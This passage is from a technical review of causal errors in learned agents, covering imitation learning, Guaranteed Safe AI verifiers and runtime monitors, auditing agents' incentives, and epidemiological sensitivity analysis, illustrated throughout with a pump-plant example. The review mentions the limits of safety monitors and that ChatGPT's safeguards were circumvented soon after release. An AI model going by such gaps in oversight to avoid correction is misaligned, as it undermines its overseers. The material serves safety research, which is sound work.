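De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to experiment with a network trained to work with any subset of its inputs ignored. They let it act with different subsets and kept the inputs that went with high total reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance. It worked less well when they scrambled the hill task's inputs so that each number mixed several variables.

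Wen, Lin and colleagues noted in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that these environments were simplified, with the misleading variable added on purpose. They studied a common case that arises naturally, in which an imitator given a history of observations learns to repeat the previous action.

The problem still appears in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which left a large robot model unchanged and trained a small network to correct its actions, using moments when a human operator took over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and then has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large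 model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. A correction network that received the large model's action lowered this to 40.0%, while one that didn't receive it raised success to 95.0%. The number of trials was small, and the pad's average overlap with its target rose from 39.3% to 50.9% even with the network that received the large model's action.

"Causal confusion" may not be the best name for this failure. Guo and colleagues prove that the small network's problem is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch, so a shortage of data explains much of the damage. They acknowledge that other researchers have blamed similar failures on feedback, in which an agent's own actions lead it into unfamiliar states.

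### Learning from several agents

When several agents act together, each one's intentions can be a hidden confounder. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, instead of when the light turns green. Their solution is to add randomness to the demonstrations. With probability σ each agent acts at random, and otherwise it follows the expert policy:

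P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × expert policy + σ × random policy.

The experiments used 1,240 models trained on three simulated coordination tasks, in which agents open doors in sequence, navigate around each other, or pass in a narrow corridor. The models then had to predict the behaviour of adversarial agents, which was very different from the demonstrations. Prediction error fell steadily as σ increased, by up to a factor of about 100 in the navigation task. Collecting more demonstrations at the same σ made little difference.

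The models also used a causal graph, estimated from the demonstrations, to weight their inputs. Models with more accurate graphs made better predictions, but this correlation was confounded, because a higher σ improved both. At a fixed σ, a model without a graph did just as well when it could observe everything. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none. In a version of the door task where the door opened three steps after an agent pressed the switch, models that used fewer than three past steps never detected the link.

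Relying on randomness requires more demonstrations as the number of agents grows. For small finite environments, Ghosh and colleagues proved an error bound that scales as 1/√(Nσⁿ) for N demonstrations and n agents. At σ = 0.1, moving from two agents to four multiplies the demonstrations needed for the same bound by 100. Models also transferred less well to altered layouts when σ was very high. Random actions can be dangerous outside a simulation, and Ghosh and colleagues advise against using them there without a separate safety system.

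The method assumes that hidden intentions affect the environment only through the agents' actions. Wear at the plant breaks this assumption because it causes failures directly. If the operators had tossed a coin for half of their decisions about whether to throttle a pump, the log would show a failure rate of 21.25% for throttled pumps and 20.5% for the rest, so throttling would still look slightly harmful. They would have to use the coin for about 55% of decisions before the combined log showed a lower failure rate for throttled pumps. But if the log marked which decisions were decided by coin toss, those entries alone would, on average, give the correct rates of 17.5% with throttling and 25% without, however few entries there were.

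### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and want to add mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so it can fail in the real world if the model contains causal errors.

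Suppose the plant's specification allows at most 20% of pumps to fail. A verifier that uses the pump agent's model would certify leaving pumps alone, with a predicted failure rate of 16%, and reject throttling, with a predicted rate of 25%. Both proofs would be valid. But in the real plant, leaving pumps alone breaks the limit, with a failure rate of 25%, and throttling meets it, with a rate of 17.5%.

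Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from, for example, the scientific literature |
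| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The pump agent's model is at Level 1. An expert audit at Level 3 might catch its mistake if one of the experts thought of wear. The framework also allows the verifier to check a set of models. Neither action keeps failures below 20% under all three pump models, so the verifier would certify neither. That is safer than a false certificate, but the plant still has to decide what to do with the pump.

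The case for the approach starts with the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Test results also apply to deployment only if deployment resembles the tests. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

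The main criticism, which Hatfield-Dodds makes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that the approach only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort analysing specific threats directly. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

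Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument seems incomplete, since an AI could have an accurate model that no human can read or check. They also suggest allowing for error in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. An estimate of ε from the operators' log would not cover the agent's own decisions.

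*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth lies within its bounds. For instance, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The essay also recommends a monitor that compares predictions with events and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. At the plant, the predicted rate would be 16 failures per hundred pumps and the actual rate about 25, so the monitor would probably raise the alarm after a few hundred pumps. The monitor could not detect harm to a reactor whose temperature nobody recorded, or a wrong model that the agent's own experience keeps confirming.

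Structural causal world models are meant to make causal assumptions easier to inspect. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) combines a structural causal model with explicit rules and probabilities to describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely. Its driving examples show how engineers could trace a hazard to its causes and derive safety requirements. Engineers can dispute the causal links in such a model, though they may still overlook any that are missing.

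Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began building support in early 2024 for deploying powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme now aims to have teams of AI agents model and verify critical systems. ARIA (2025) said it was interested in protecting infrastructure with verified software partly because of the need for faster results. Software is also easier to prove things about, because programmers know the rules of a program better than anyone knows the rules of how a pump wears.

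### Errors in the auditor's model of the agent

The auditor also needs a causal model of the agent, which can be wrong too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its test adds a node to the causal graph for each variable's mechanism and checks whether changing one mechanism changes another.

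Kenton and colleagues used this method to re-examine a proposal for safer recommender systems. Such systems may push users towards extreme views because users with those views are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others had suggested that developers reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Their causal graph indicated that the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions, so they judged it safe. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers would often train the click predictor on data from past users. The way people's opinions respond to recommendations would then influence the predictor and, through it, the system's policy. The original graph looked the same with or without this influence.

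Auditors can also misjudge actor-critic systems, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose what to do. An auditor who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its environment. Kenton and colleagues' method correctly identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, but it merges a human and a robot into a single agent when they share a goal, and its results depend on which variables the auditor includes.

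The pump agent shows how such a mistake could undermine an audit. Its policy is fixed after training, so it would keep leaving pumps alone even if throttling became far more effective. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the fixed policy counts as an agent only when taken together with its training process. An auditor who considered only the fixed policy would assume that correcting the model changes nothing. In the formula, a(w, s) would equal a(m, s) for every w, so D would always be zero and every causal error would look harmless.

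## Sensitivity analysis for a single decision

To decide whether a causal error is safety-relevant, an auditor needs a set of plausible models, and the log doesn't determine how wide that set should be. Epidemiologists handle the same problem with sensitivity analysis, in which they calculate how strong an unspecified hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The conclusion is fairly safe if only an implausibly strong confounder could overturn it, but if a weak one could, someone should look for better evidence before acting.

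The risk remains even when many studies agree. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes a 1990 review which concluded that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off already. The pump agent makes the opposite mistake, because operators treated the pumps in the worst condition.

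### From smoking to the bounding factor

The method began with a dispute about whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), replied that smokers' risk, about nine times that of non-smokers, was too high for this to explain. Even if the gene caused every case, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of any such factor.

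Cornfield's inequality limits one of the confounder's two links, the one with the action. A sharper result uses both. Suppose that throttling has no effect, and that worn pumps fail g times as often as sound ones. Let s be the share of throttled pumps that are worn, and suppose this is k times the share among pumps left alone. The ratio of the two logged failure rates is then

[1 + (g − 1)s] / [1 + (g − 1)s/k].

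When k is above 1, this ratio grows with s, so it is largest when every throttled pump is worn (s = 1). It then equals gk / (g + k − 1). Writing RR1 for k, the link with the action, and RR2 for g, the link with the outcome, gives the bounding factor:

B = RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1).

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) extended this to hidden confounders of any kind, including several at once. The proof, in the paper's eAppendix, rewrites the average risk in each group as a mixture of the highest and lowest risks that the confounder can produce, which reduces the general case to the one with two levels. The logged risk ratio is at most B times the true one, even if throttling has an effect of its own. As RR2 grows without limit, B approaches RR1, which gives Cornfield's inequality again.

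For the pump, the logged risk ratio is 0.25/0.16 = 1.5625. Wear is four times as common among throttled pumps (80% against 20%), so RR1 = 4. Worn pumps fail six times as often as sound ones when throttled (0.30 against 0.05) and four times as often when left alone (0.40 against 0.10). RR2 is the larger of these, 6. So

B = 4 × 6 / (4 + 6 − 1) = 2.67

and the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.5625/2.67 = 0.59. In fact it is 0.175/0.25 = 0.70. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which every throttled pump is worn, whereas at this plant a fifth of them are sound.

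The same confounding could also have hidden harm. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives the bound for the other direction, multiplying by a bounding factor instead of dividing. Without knowing which way wear influenced the operators, an auditor could conclude only that the true ratio lies between 0.59 and 4.17.

### The E-value

An auditor rarely knows RR1 and RR2. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting one number instead, the E-value: the strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, to explain away the whole association. Setting both links to E and the bounding factor to the observed ratio RR gives

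RR = E² / (2E − 1), or E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0,

and the larger solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For the pump, this is 1.5625 + √(1.5625 × 0.5625) = 1.5625 + 0.9375 = 2.5. A hidden confounder with two links of 2.5 could produce the logged ratio even if throttling had no effect. If one link is weaker than 2.5, the other has to be stronger, and neither can be below 1.5625. If the risk ratio is below 1, the formula uses its inverse.

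In VanderWeele and Ding's main example, a study of infants in Brazil, those fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those who were only breastfed, which gives an E-value of 7.26. The researchers hadn't adjusted for the mother's smoking. If smoking raised the death rate fourfold and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, the bounding factor would be 1.6 and the risk ratio would still be about 2.4. Breastfeeding's association with childhood leukaemia is much weaker, with a risk ratio of 0.80 and an E-value of 1.8.

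A bigger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not raise the E-value of the estimate itself, so VanderWeele and Ding also calculate an E-value for the end of the interval nearer to "no effect". With 1,000 pumps in the log, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.21 to 2.01, and the E-value for the lower end is 1.7. With a million pumps, that E-value would be close to 2.5, and logging more pumps would not raise it above that.

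### Limits on the operators' habits

The E-value describes a ratio, while an agent that compares actions needs a range for each action's failure rate. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, provides one by limiting how far a hidden variable could have shifted the operators' decisions. Let the odds of throttling be the probability of throttling divided by the probability of not throttling. The model assumes that, among pumps that look the same in the log,

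1/Λ ≤ (odds of throttling given the hidden variable) / (odds of throttling in the log) ≤ Λ.

When Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. The operators throttled half of all pumps, so the odds of throttling in the log are 1. The odds were 0.8/0.2 = 4 for worn pumps and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for sound pumps, so the smallest Λ at which the real plant satisfies the model is 4.

The bounds come from weighting the throttled pumps so that they represent all pumps. Each throttled pump gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its probability of being throttled. At Λ = 4 that probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the weights lie between 1.25 and 5. They must average 2 because the throttled pumps are half of all pumps.

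A quarter of the throttled pumps failed. The failure rate is highest when the survivors get the minimum weight, 1.25. That leaves a weight of (2 − 0.75 × 1.25)/0.25 = 4.25 for each failed pump, so the rate is 0.25 × 4.25/2 = 0.531. The rate is lowest when the failed pumps get the minimum weight, which makes it 0.25 × 1.25/2 = 0.156.

Of the pumps left alone, 16% failed. Here the failed pumps can take the maximum weight of 5, which gives 0.16 × 5/2 = 0.40, or the minimum weight of 1.25, which gives 0.16 × 1.25/2 = 0.10.

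| Action | Logged rate | True rate | Bounds at Λ = 4 | Bounds if the average weight is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.156 to 0.531 | 0.077 to 0.571 |
| Leave alone | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.045 to 0.432 |

The last column drops the requirement that the weights average 2 and divides by their actual total instead. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2024) points out that methods that relax such constraints are easier to compute but give needlessly wide ranges. It shows how to impose the constraints when the log records many features of each case.

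The ranking of the two actions becomes uncertain long before Λ = 4. For any Λ, the weights at this plant lie between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. At moderate values of Λ, the lowest rate under throttling is 0.25 × (1 + 1/Λ)/2, and the highest rate for pumps left alone is 0.16 × (1 + Λ)/2. Since 1 + Λ is Λ times 1 + 1/Λ, the two are equal when

Λ = 0.25/0.16 = 1.56.

Both rates are then 0.205, the plant's overall failure rate under the operators, and throttling does nothing.

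A confounder of 1.56 is enough here, even though the E-value is 2.5, because Tan's model limits only the link between the hidden variable and the action. Under that model, the hidden variable could determine the outcome completely, in which case the operators would only have needed to throttle 61% of the pumps that were going to fail anyway. Reporting Λ therefore requires no assumption about how strongly the hidden variable affects failures, but the answer is more pessimistic.

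An older model, by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, compares cases with each other instead of with the average. Its parameter Γ is the largest ratio between the odds of treatment for any two cases that look alike in the records. The odds were 4 for a worn pump and 1/4 for a sound one, so Γ = 16. Zhao and colleagues proved that a limit of Λ in Tan's model allows Γ up to Λ², the value reached here, and that a limit of Γ in Rosenbaum's model keeps Λ at or below Γ. An auditor who reads "4" in a report has to check which model it belongs to. Rosenbaum's model suits studies that match each treated case with a similar untreated one, while Tan's suits estimates that use weights.

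Both models apply one limit to every case, which is a problem if a few cases have extreme confounding. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) gives the example of people under so much peer pressure that they are almost certain to smoke, and develops a version of Tan's model for such cases. At the plant, no finite Λ would hold if the operators always throttled leaking pumps and the log didn't record leaks, even if only one pump in a thousand leaked.

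Bounds from a finite log also have a margin of error, which Zhao and colleagues estimate by resampling the data many times and recomputing the bounds each time. In simulations with 200 cases, intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it about 9% to 13% of the time when treatment was reasonably mixed, but up to 34% of the time when some cases had almost no chance of treatment. Audits are likely to face this problem often, because agents often learn from experts who nearly always act the same way in a given state.

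### The smallest violation that changes an action

Epidemiologists usually want to know how much confounding would explain away an estimated effect. For an agent, it is more useful to know the smallest violation of a causal assumption that would change the action it chooses. The two amounts can differ greatly because the choice also depends on the action's other benefits and drawbacks.

To find how much confounding would move a ratio from RR to another value T, one divides RR by T and applies VanderWeele and Ding's formula to the result. Suppose the plant's managers think throttling is worthwhile only if it cuts failures by at least a fifth, which means a true ratio of 0.8 or less. Then 1.5625/0.8 = 1.95, and the E-value for changing the decision is 3.3 instead of 2.5.

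An auditor using Tan's model can include costs directly. Throttling may save energy or lose production, and the table below measures both effects in failures per shift. Using the logged rates, the agent leaves the pump alone in every row.

| Other consequences of throttling | Smallest Λ at which throttling could be better | Better choice in the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Saves energy worth 0.08 failures | 1.05 | Throttle |
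| None | 1.56 | Throttle |
| Loses production worth 0.05 failures | 1.98 | Throttle |
| Loses production worth 0.10 failures | 2.45 | Leave alone |

These values come from setting the gap between the two bounds, 0.16 × (1 + Λ)/2 − 0.25 × (1 + 1/Λ)/2, equal to the net cost of throttling. The evidence about throttling is the same in all four rows, but in the top row an almost undetectable habit among the operators would be enough to make the agent's choice wrong. The bottom row shows the limits of the exercise, because the agent is right to leave the pump alone even though the real confounding, at Λ = 4, is well above 2.45. A violation above the smallest value that could change the choice makes it possible, but not certain, that a different choice is correct.

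The same calculations give the set W of plausible models used in the test for safety-relevance. Let W contain every model that fits the log and stays within a given Λ, and suppose throttling has no other consequences. The worst-case harm D passes a threshold of 0.05 at Λ = 1.98 and 0.10 at Λ = 2.45. At Λ = 4 it reaches 0.40 − 0.156 = 0.244. This would happen in a plant where half of the pumps are worn, worn pumps fail 80% of the time if left alone and 31% if throttled, and sound pumps never fail. If the operators' habits were unchanged, the plant's log would show the same 0.25 and 0.16.

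Choosing the action with the best worst case protects an agent from overconfidence in its log, but the agent can still choose the wrong action when the log is misleading. Ishikawa and colleagues study this rule for decisions learned from confounded records, such as medical records that omit patients' wealth even though it affects both their treatment and their health. The rule fails at the pump plant. With Λ = 4, the worst case is 0.531 under throttling and 0.40 otherwise, so the agent would go on leaving pumps alone. It would do the same if it minimised its greatest possible regret, which is 0.244 for leaving pumps alone and 0.375 + 0.056 = 0.431 for throttling them. The analysis is useful here because it shows that a fairly weak confounder could reverse the ranking, which is a reason to run an experiment.

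An agent acts in many situations, and each needs its own bounds. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the bounds directly from a dataset, a question and a confounding limit. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets with known mechanisms. For each one, they searched for the hidden confounding that maximized the shift in the effect minus a penalty for the size of the violation, and they varied the penalty to trace out the bounds at different confounding limits. This procedure produced over a billion training examples. They also describe an equivalent inverse problem, which is to find the smallest violation that allows a given value of the effect. An audit of an agent requires something close to this, with the value set at the point where the agent would switch actions.

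Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and a batch of predictions then took about three seconds. On new artificial datasets under Tan's model, the network's 90% intervals contained the correct upper bound 90.3% of the time and the correct lower bound 89.5% of the time. An auditor could use such a network to scan thousands of situations for fragile choices, then compute exact bounds for those. Nobody has yet shown that the network stays accurate on logs unlike its training data, which might include logs from an unusual group of operators.

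These methods come from studies of patients and recorded decisions. When adapted to find the violation that changes an agent's planned action, they still need testing on trained agents. They also cover only one decision at a time, and small violations can compound when an agent acts over many steps.

### How strong a confounder is plausible

Whether an E-value of 2.5 is large depends on what else could have influenced the operators. VanderWeele and Ding set no cut-off, because they think the 0.05 cut-off for p-values has done harm. They do say that in medicine and social science, a variable that at least doubles or triples both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome is fairly rare. By that standard, 2.5 would look moderately reassuring, and wear, with links of 4 and 6, would look implausible. But the operators decided which pumps to throttle by listening to them. When an agent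 learns from experts, the variable missing from the record may be one that it was the experts' job to notice, so the norms of medical research are a poor guide to its strength.

Critics of the E-value also complain that researchers report it mechanically. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, respond to a survey by Manuel Blum and colleagues of 87 papers that used it. Only 34 of those papers named a specific confounder that might be missing, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. Researchers may also be more willing to publish an E-value when it is large. VanderWeele and Mathur accept that people misuse the measure, but they note that 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis from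 everyone, so that researchers can't choose when to report it. They also ask researchers to give the E-value for the confidence interval, discuss which confounders could be missing, and compare the E-value with the strength of known variables.

That seems a good answer to selective reporting, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about scale, because the comparison still takes judgement. VanderWeele and Mathur add that if three or four important confounders are known to be missing, even a large E-value is weak evidence, and the researcher should find other data.

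Benchmarking compares a hypothetical confounder with measured variables. Suppose the strongest variable in the pump log were the manufacturer, with links of 2 to both throttling and failure. A hidden confounder of equal strength would have a bounding factor of 4/3, which would lower an adjusted risk ratio of 1.56 only to 1.17. The auditor might conclude the agent was right to leave pumps alone. Benchmarking helps when the record includes the main reasons for people's decisions, but misleads when the missing variable matters more than any recorded one. A negative control, such as an outcome that wear can affect but throttling cannot, may give more direct evidence of hidden confounding.

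Another measure, the robustness value, makes benchmarking easier with regression models. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the action and the outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, present it and the E-value as the two common statistics for this purpose. The robustness value for the pump log is about 11%. Wear explains only 7.5% of the remaining variation in failures, but it explains 36% of the variation in throttling, which is far enough above 11% that wear reverses the result. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of human pressure on the environment in Colombia, uses a related measure and compares the strength a hidden factor would need with that of the most influential measured factor.

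Researchers disagree about whether a sensitivity parameter needs a concrete interpretation. Rosenbaum and some econometricians hold that the baseline model may be wrong for many reasons, so it is enough to measure how wrong it could be. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, reply that nobody can judge whether a violation is plausible without knowing what it represents. They use the number of hidden types of people as their parameter. In a well-known dataset on job training, the effect estimated by a standard method was about 0.07. With two hidden types, the effect would be either 0.28 or 0.56. With three or four, the range of effects consistent with the data is as wide as it would be with no limit on the number of types.

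Jun and Zincenko's argument is stronger for an audit, because engineers at the plant could judge whether operators might be four times as likely to throttle a noisy pump, but few could judge whether Λ = 1.56 is large.

These measures cover only confounding. In the earlier pump log, operators recorded a pump only if they throttled it or it failed. In that log, 25% of throttled pumps failed and 100% of the others did, so the inverse risk ratio is 4 and the E-value is 4 + √12 ≈ 7.5. That is higher than the E-value for formula feeding and infant deaths, but most of the association comes from which pumps the operators recorded. VanderWeele and Ding list selection, measurement error and missing data among the problems the E-value doesn't address.

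Language models may help with the part of the work that takes imagination. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the main details of four published health studies, without the formula for the E-value. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The first three also gave verdicts on confounding that broadly followed the size of the E-value, such as "unlikely" for an E-value of 4.25. DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time.

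All four models made sensible suggestions when asked for three possible hidden confounders per study. For smoking and lung scarring, they proposed exposure to dust at work and genetic susceptibility, neither of which the original researchers had measured. The test was small, and the models could have seen the answers in training because all four studies had already published their E-values. The arithmetic is the easy part for an auditor, so a model that read the pump log and suggested that the operators could hear worn bearings would be more useful than one that calculated the figure of 2.5, though someone would still have to check the suggestion at the pumps.

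## Sensitivity analysis for sequences of decisions

The bounds on the pump's failure rate cover a single shift. An agent that runs the plant makes the same decision hundreds of times, and the operators in its log may have acted on unrecorded information each time. How far the error can grow depends mainly on whether the hidden variable lasts from one decision to the next.

### Judging a policy from another policy's records

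Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would perform, using only records of what happened under a different policy. An auditor could use it to judge the pump agent from the operators' log before the agent controls anything. The classic method, importance sampling, gives each logged sequence a weight. For each step t, let ρₜ be the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the operators would, given everything in the log up to then. The estimate is

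average of (total reward × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T).

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from decisions made under an old one, is correct only under sequential ignorability. This assumption requires that at every step, given the recorded history, the operators' choice is independent of how events would unfold under each possible series of actions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that the assumption almost always fails when the old policy is unknown. Clinicians, for example, act on how a patient looks and on conversations that are not recorded in the medical record.

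Their simplest example shows how the error compounds. In a version for pumps, half the pumps have a flaw that makes them fail by the end of ten shifts, whatever the operators do. The operators can hear the flaw, and on each shift they throttle 60% of flawed pumps and 40% of sound ones. The odds of throttling are therefore 1.5 for flawed pumps, 1/1.5 for sound pumps and 1 overall. Each group's odds differ from the overall odds by a factor of 1.5, so Λ in Tan's model is 1.5.

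In a million ten-shift sequences, the operators would throttle a flawed pump on all ten shifts in about 3,023 of them and a sound pump on all ten in about 52, a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Importance sampling would estimate that 98% of pumps fail if the agent always throttles and 2% if it never does, but the true figure is 50% in both cases. After one shift, the same behavior would give estimates of 60% and 40%. If the operators had throttled 80% of flawed pumps and 20% of sound ones, the ratio after ten shifts would be over a million.

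Bounds that allow for such a confounder widen at the same rate. When both actions are equally common, Λ = 1.5 lets each step's weight vary by a factor of 1.5, so the product of the weights over ten steps can vary by a factor of 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that beyond a handful of decisions, such bounds are uninformative at any realistic level of confounding.

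### One confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues avoid the compounding by assuming that a hidden variable affected only one decision and that the auditor knows which one. This assumption can be reasonable when an expert makes a first judgement and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other, unrecorded illnesses, such as undiagnosed heart failure, may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival. In a simulator with up to five decisions per patient, the researchers compared two policies that differed only in whether to give antibiotics at the start. They measured confounding with Rosenbaum's Γ and reported the design sensitivity, the value of Γ at which the bounds no longer show which policy is better.

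A naive lower bound multiplies every good outcome by 1/Γ and every bad one by Γ. The researchers' tighter bound also requires the weights to average one, much as the weights for the pump had to average two. In data with a true Γ of 5, the naive bounds supported antibiotics only up to an assumed Γ of 1.75, while the tighter bounds correctly supported them up to 5.6.

The other example was a simulator of speech therapy for autistic children. Clinicians decided at week 12 which slow responders should receive a speech device, and they tended to choose children they expected to benefit. In one setting, standard off-policy evaluation estimated a higher value for this adaptive policy than for giving every child a device from the start, although the adaptive policy was worse. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another setting, where the adaptive policy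 was better, the bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2.

These results depend on the later decisions being unconfounded, which was guaranteed in the simulators but would not be in a hospital. The method also needs enough logged sequences that resemble the new policy's behaviour, and Namkoong and colleagues found too few of these beyond about ten steps.

### Confounders without memory

Bounds can stay useful even when every step is confounded, if the hidden variable cannot carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the plant swapped in a randomly chosen pump before each shift. With Λ = 1.5 and the original log, the failure rate under throttling would be between 0.208 and 0.313 per shift, so ten shifts would bring between 2.1 and 3.1 failures on average. The range grows in proportion to the number of shifts instead of exponentially.

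*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses a condition of this type to bound a policy's average reward over an unlimited run. It avoids long products of weights by comparing how often the old and new policies visit each recorded state. The method assumes that the ratio of these frequencies doesn't depend on the hidden variable and that both policies stay fixed over time. In a random walk with a true average reward of 1.5, the bounds contained that value once Λ reached 3, the actual strength of the confounding. Exact bounds are hard to compute, and the computation needed for one exact method grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

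The condition holds if the hidden variable is redrawn at random at every step. Kallus and Zhou say it also holds when the hidden variable is a fixed trait, such as a patient's socio-economic status. That claim seems too broad, because if a trait affects how a patient's health changes, the ratio will usually differ between patients with the trait and those without it.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) assumes that the unobserved confounder is drawn independently at each step and that the number of steps is finite. The recorded states then form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Because the log is confounded, it does not identify the transition probabilities, so a robust Markov decision process replaces each one with the set of values that fit the log and the chosen limit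 on confounding. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the values in the set that are worst for the new policy, and this gives a lower bound on the policy's performance.

An auditor can tighten this bound by also limiting how strongly the hidden variable affects what happens next. Bruns-Smith uses a parameter Δ, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the odds of any next state from those in the log. If the variable has no effect on what happens next, it causes no bias, however strongly it influenced the operators. Here are the one-shift bounds for the pump with a hidden variable that is present half the time:

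| Action | True failure rate | Bounds with Λ = 4 | Bounds with Λ = 4 and Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0.175 | 0.156 to 0.531 | 0.210 to 0.306 |
| Leave alone | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.133 to 0.203 |

With Δ = 2 the ranges no longer overlap, which appears to prove that throttling is harmful. But both ranges miss the true rate. The real Δ is about 6.3, because sound pumps that operators throttled failed far less often than the log's average for throttled pumps. A model-based bound is tighter because it relies on an extra assumption about the mechanism. That assumption cannot be confirmed from the log, and if it is wrong, the bound can produce a false certificate.

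Bruns-Smith tested the approach on four small simulated tasks in which the new policy was better than the old one if there was no confounding. Bounds that limited only Λ stopped guaranteeing an improvement at Λ = 6 in one task and below 3 in the others. In two of the tasks, the model-based bounds guaranteed an improvement at every setting tried, up to Λ = 10 and Δ = 10.

Bruns-Smith also compared these bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues in a 20-step task where only the first decision was confounded. The new policy's value without confounding was −15.7. The model-based lower bound was −16.0, while Namkoong and colleagues' lower bound was −64.5. Much of the difference arises because Namkoong and colleagues' assumptions allow the hidden variable to persist.

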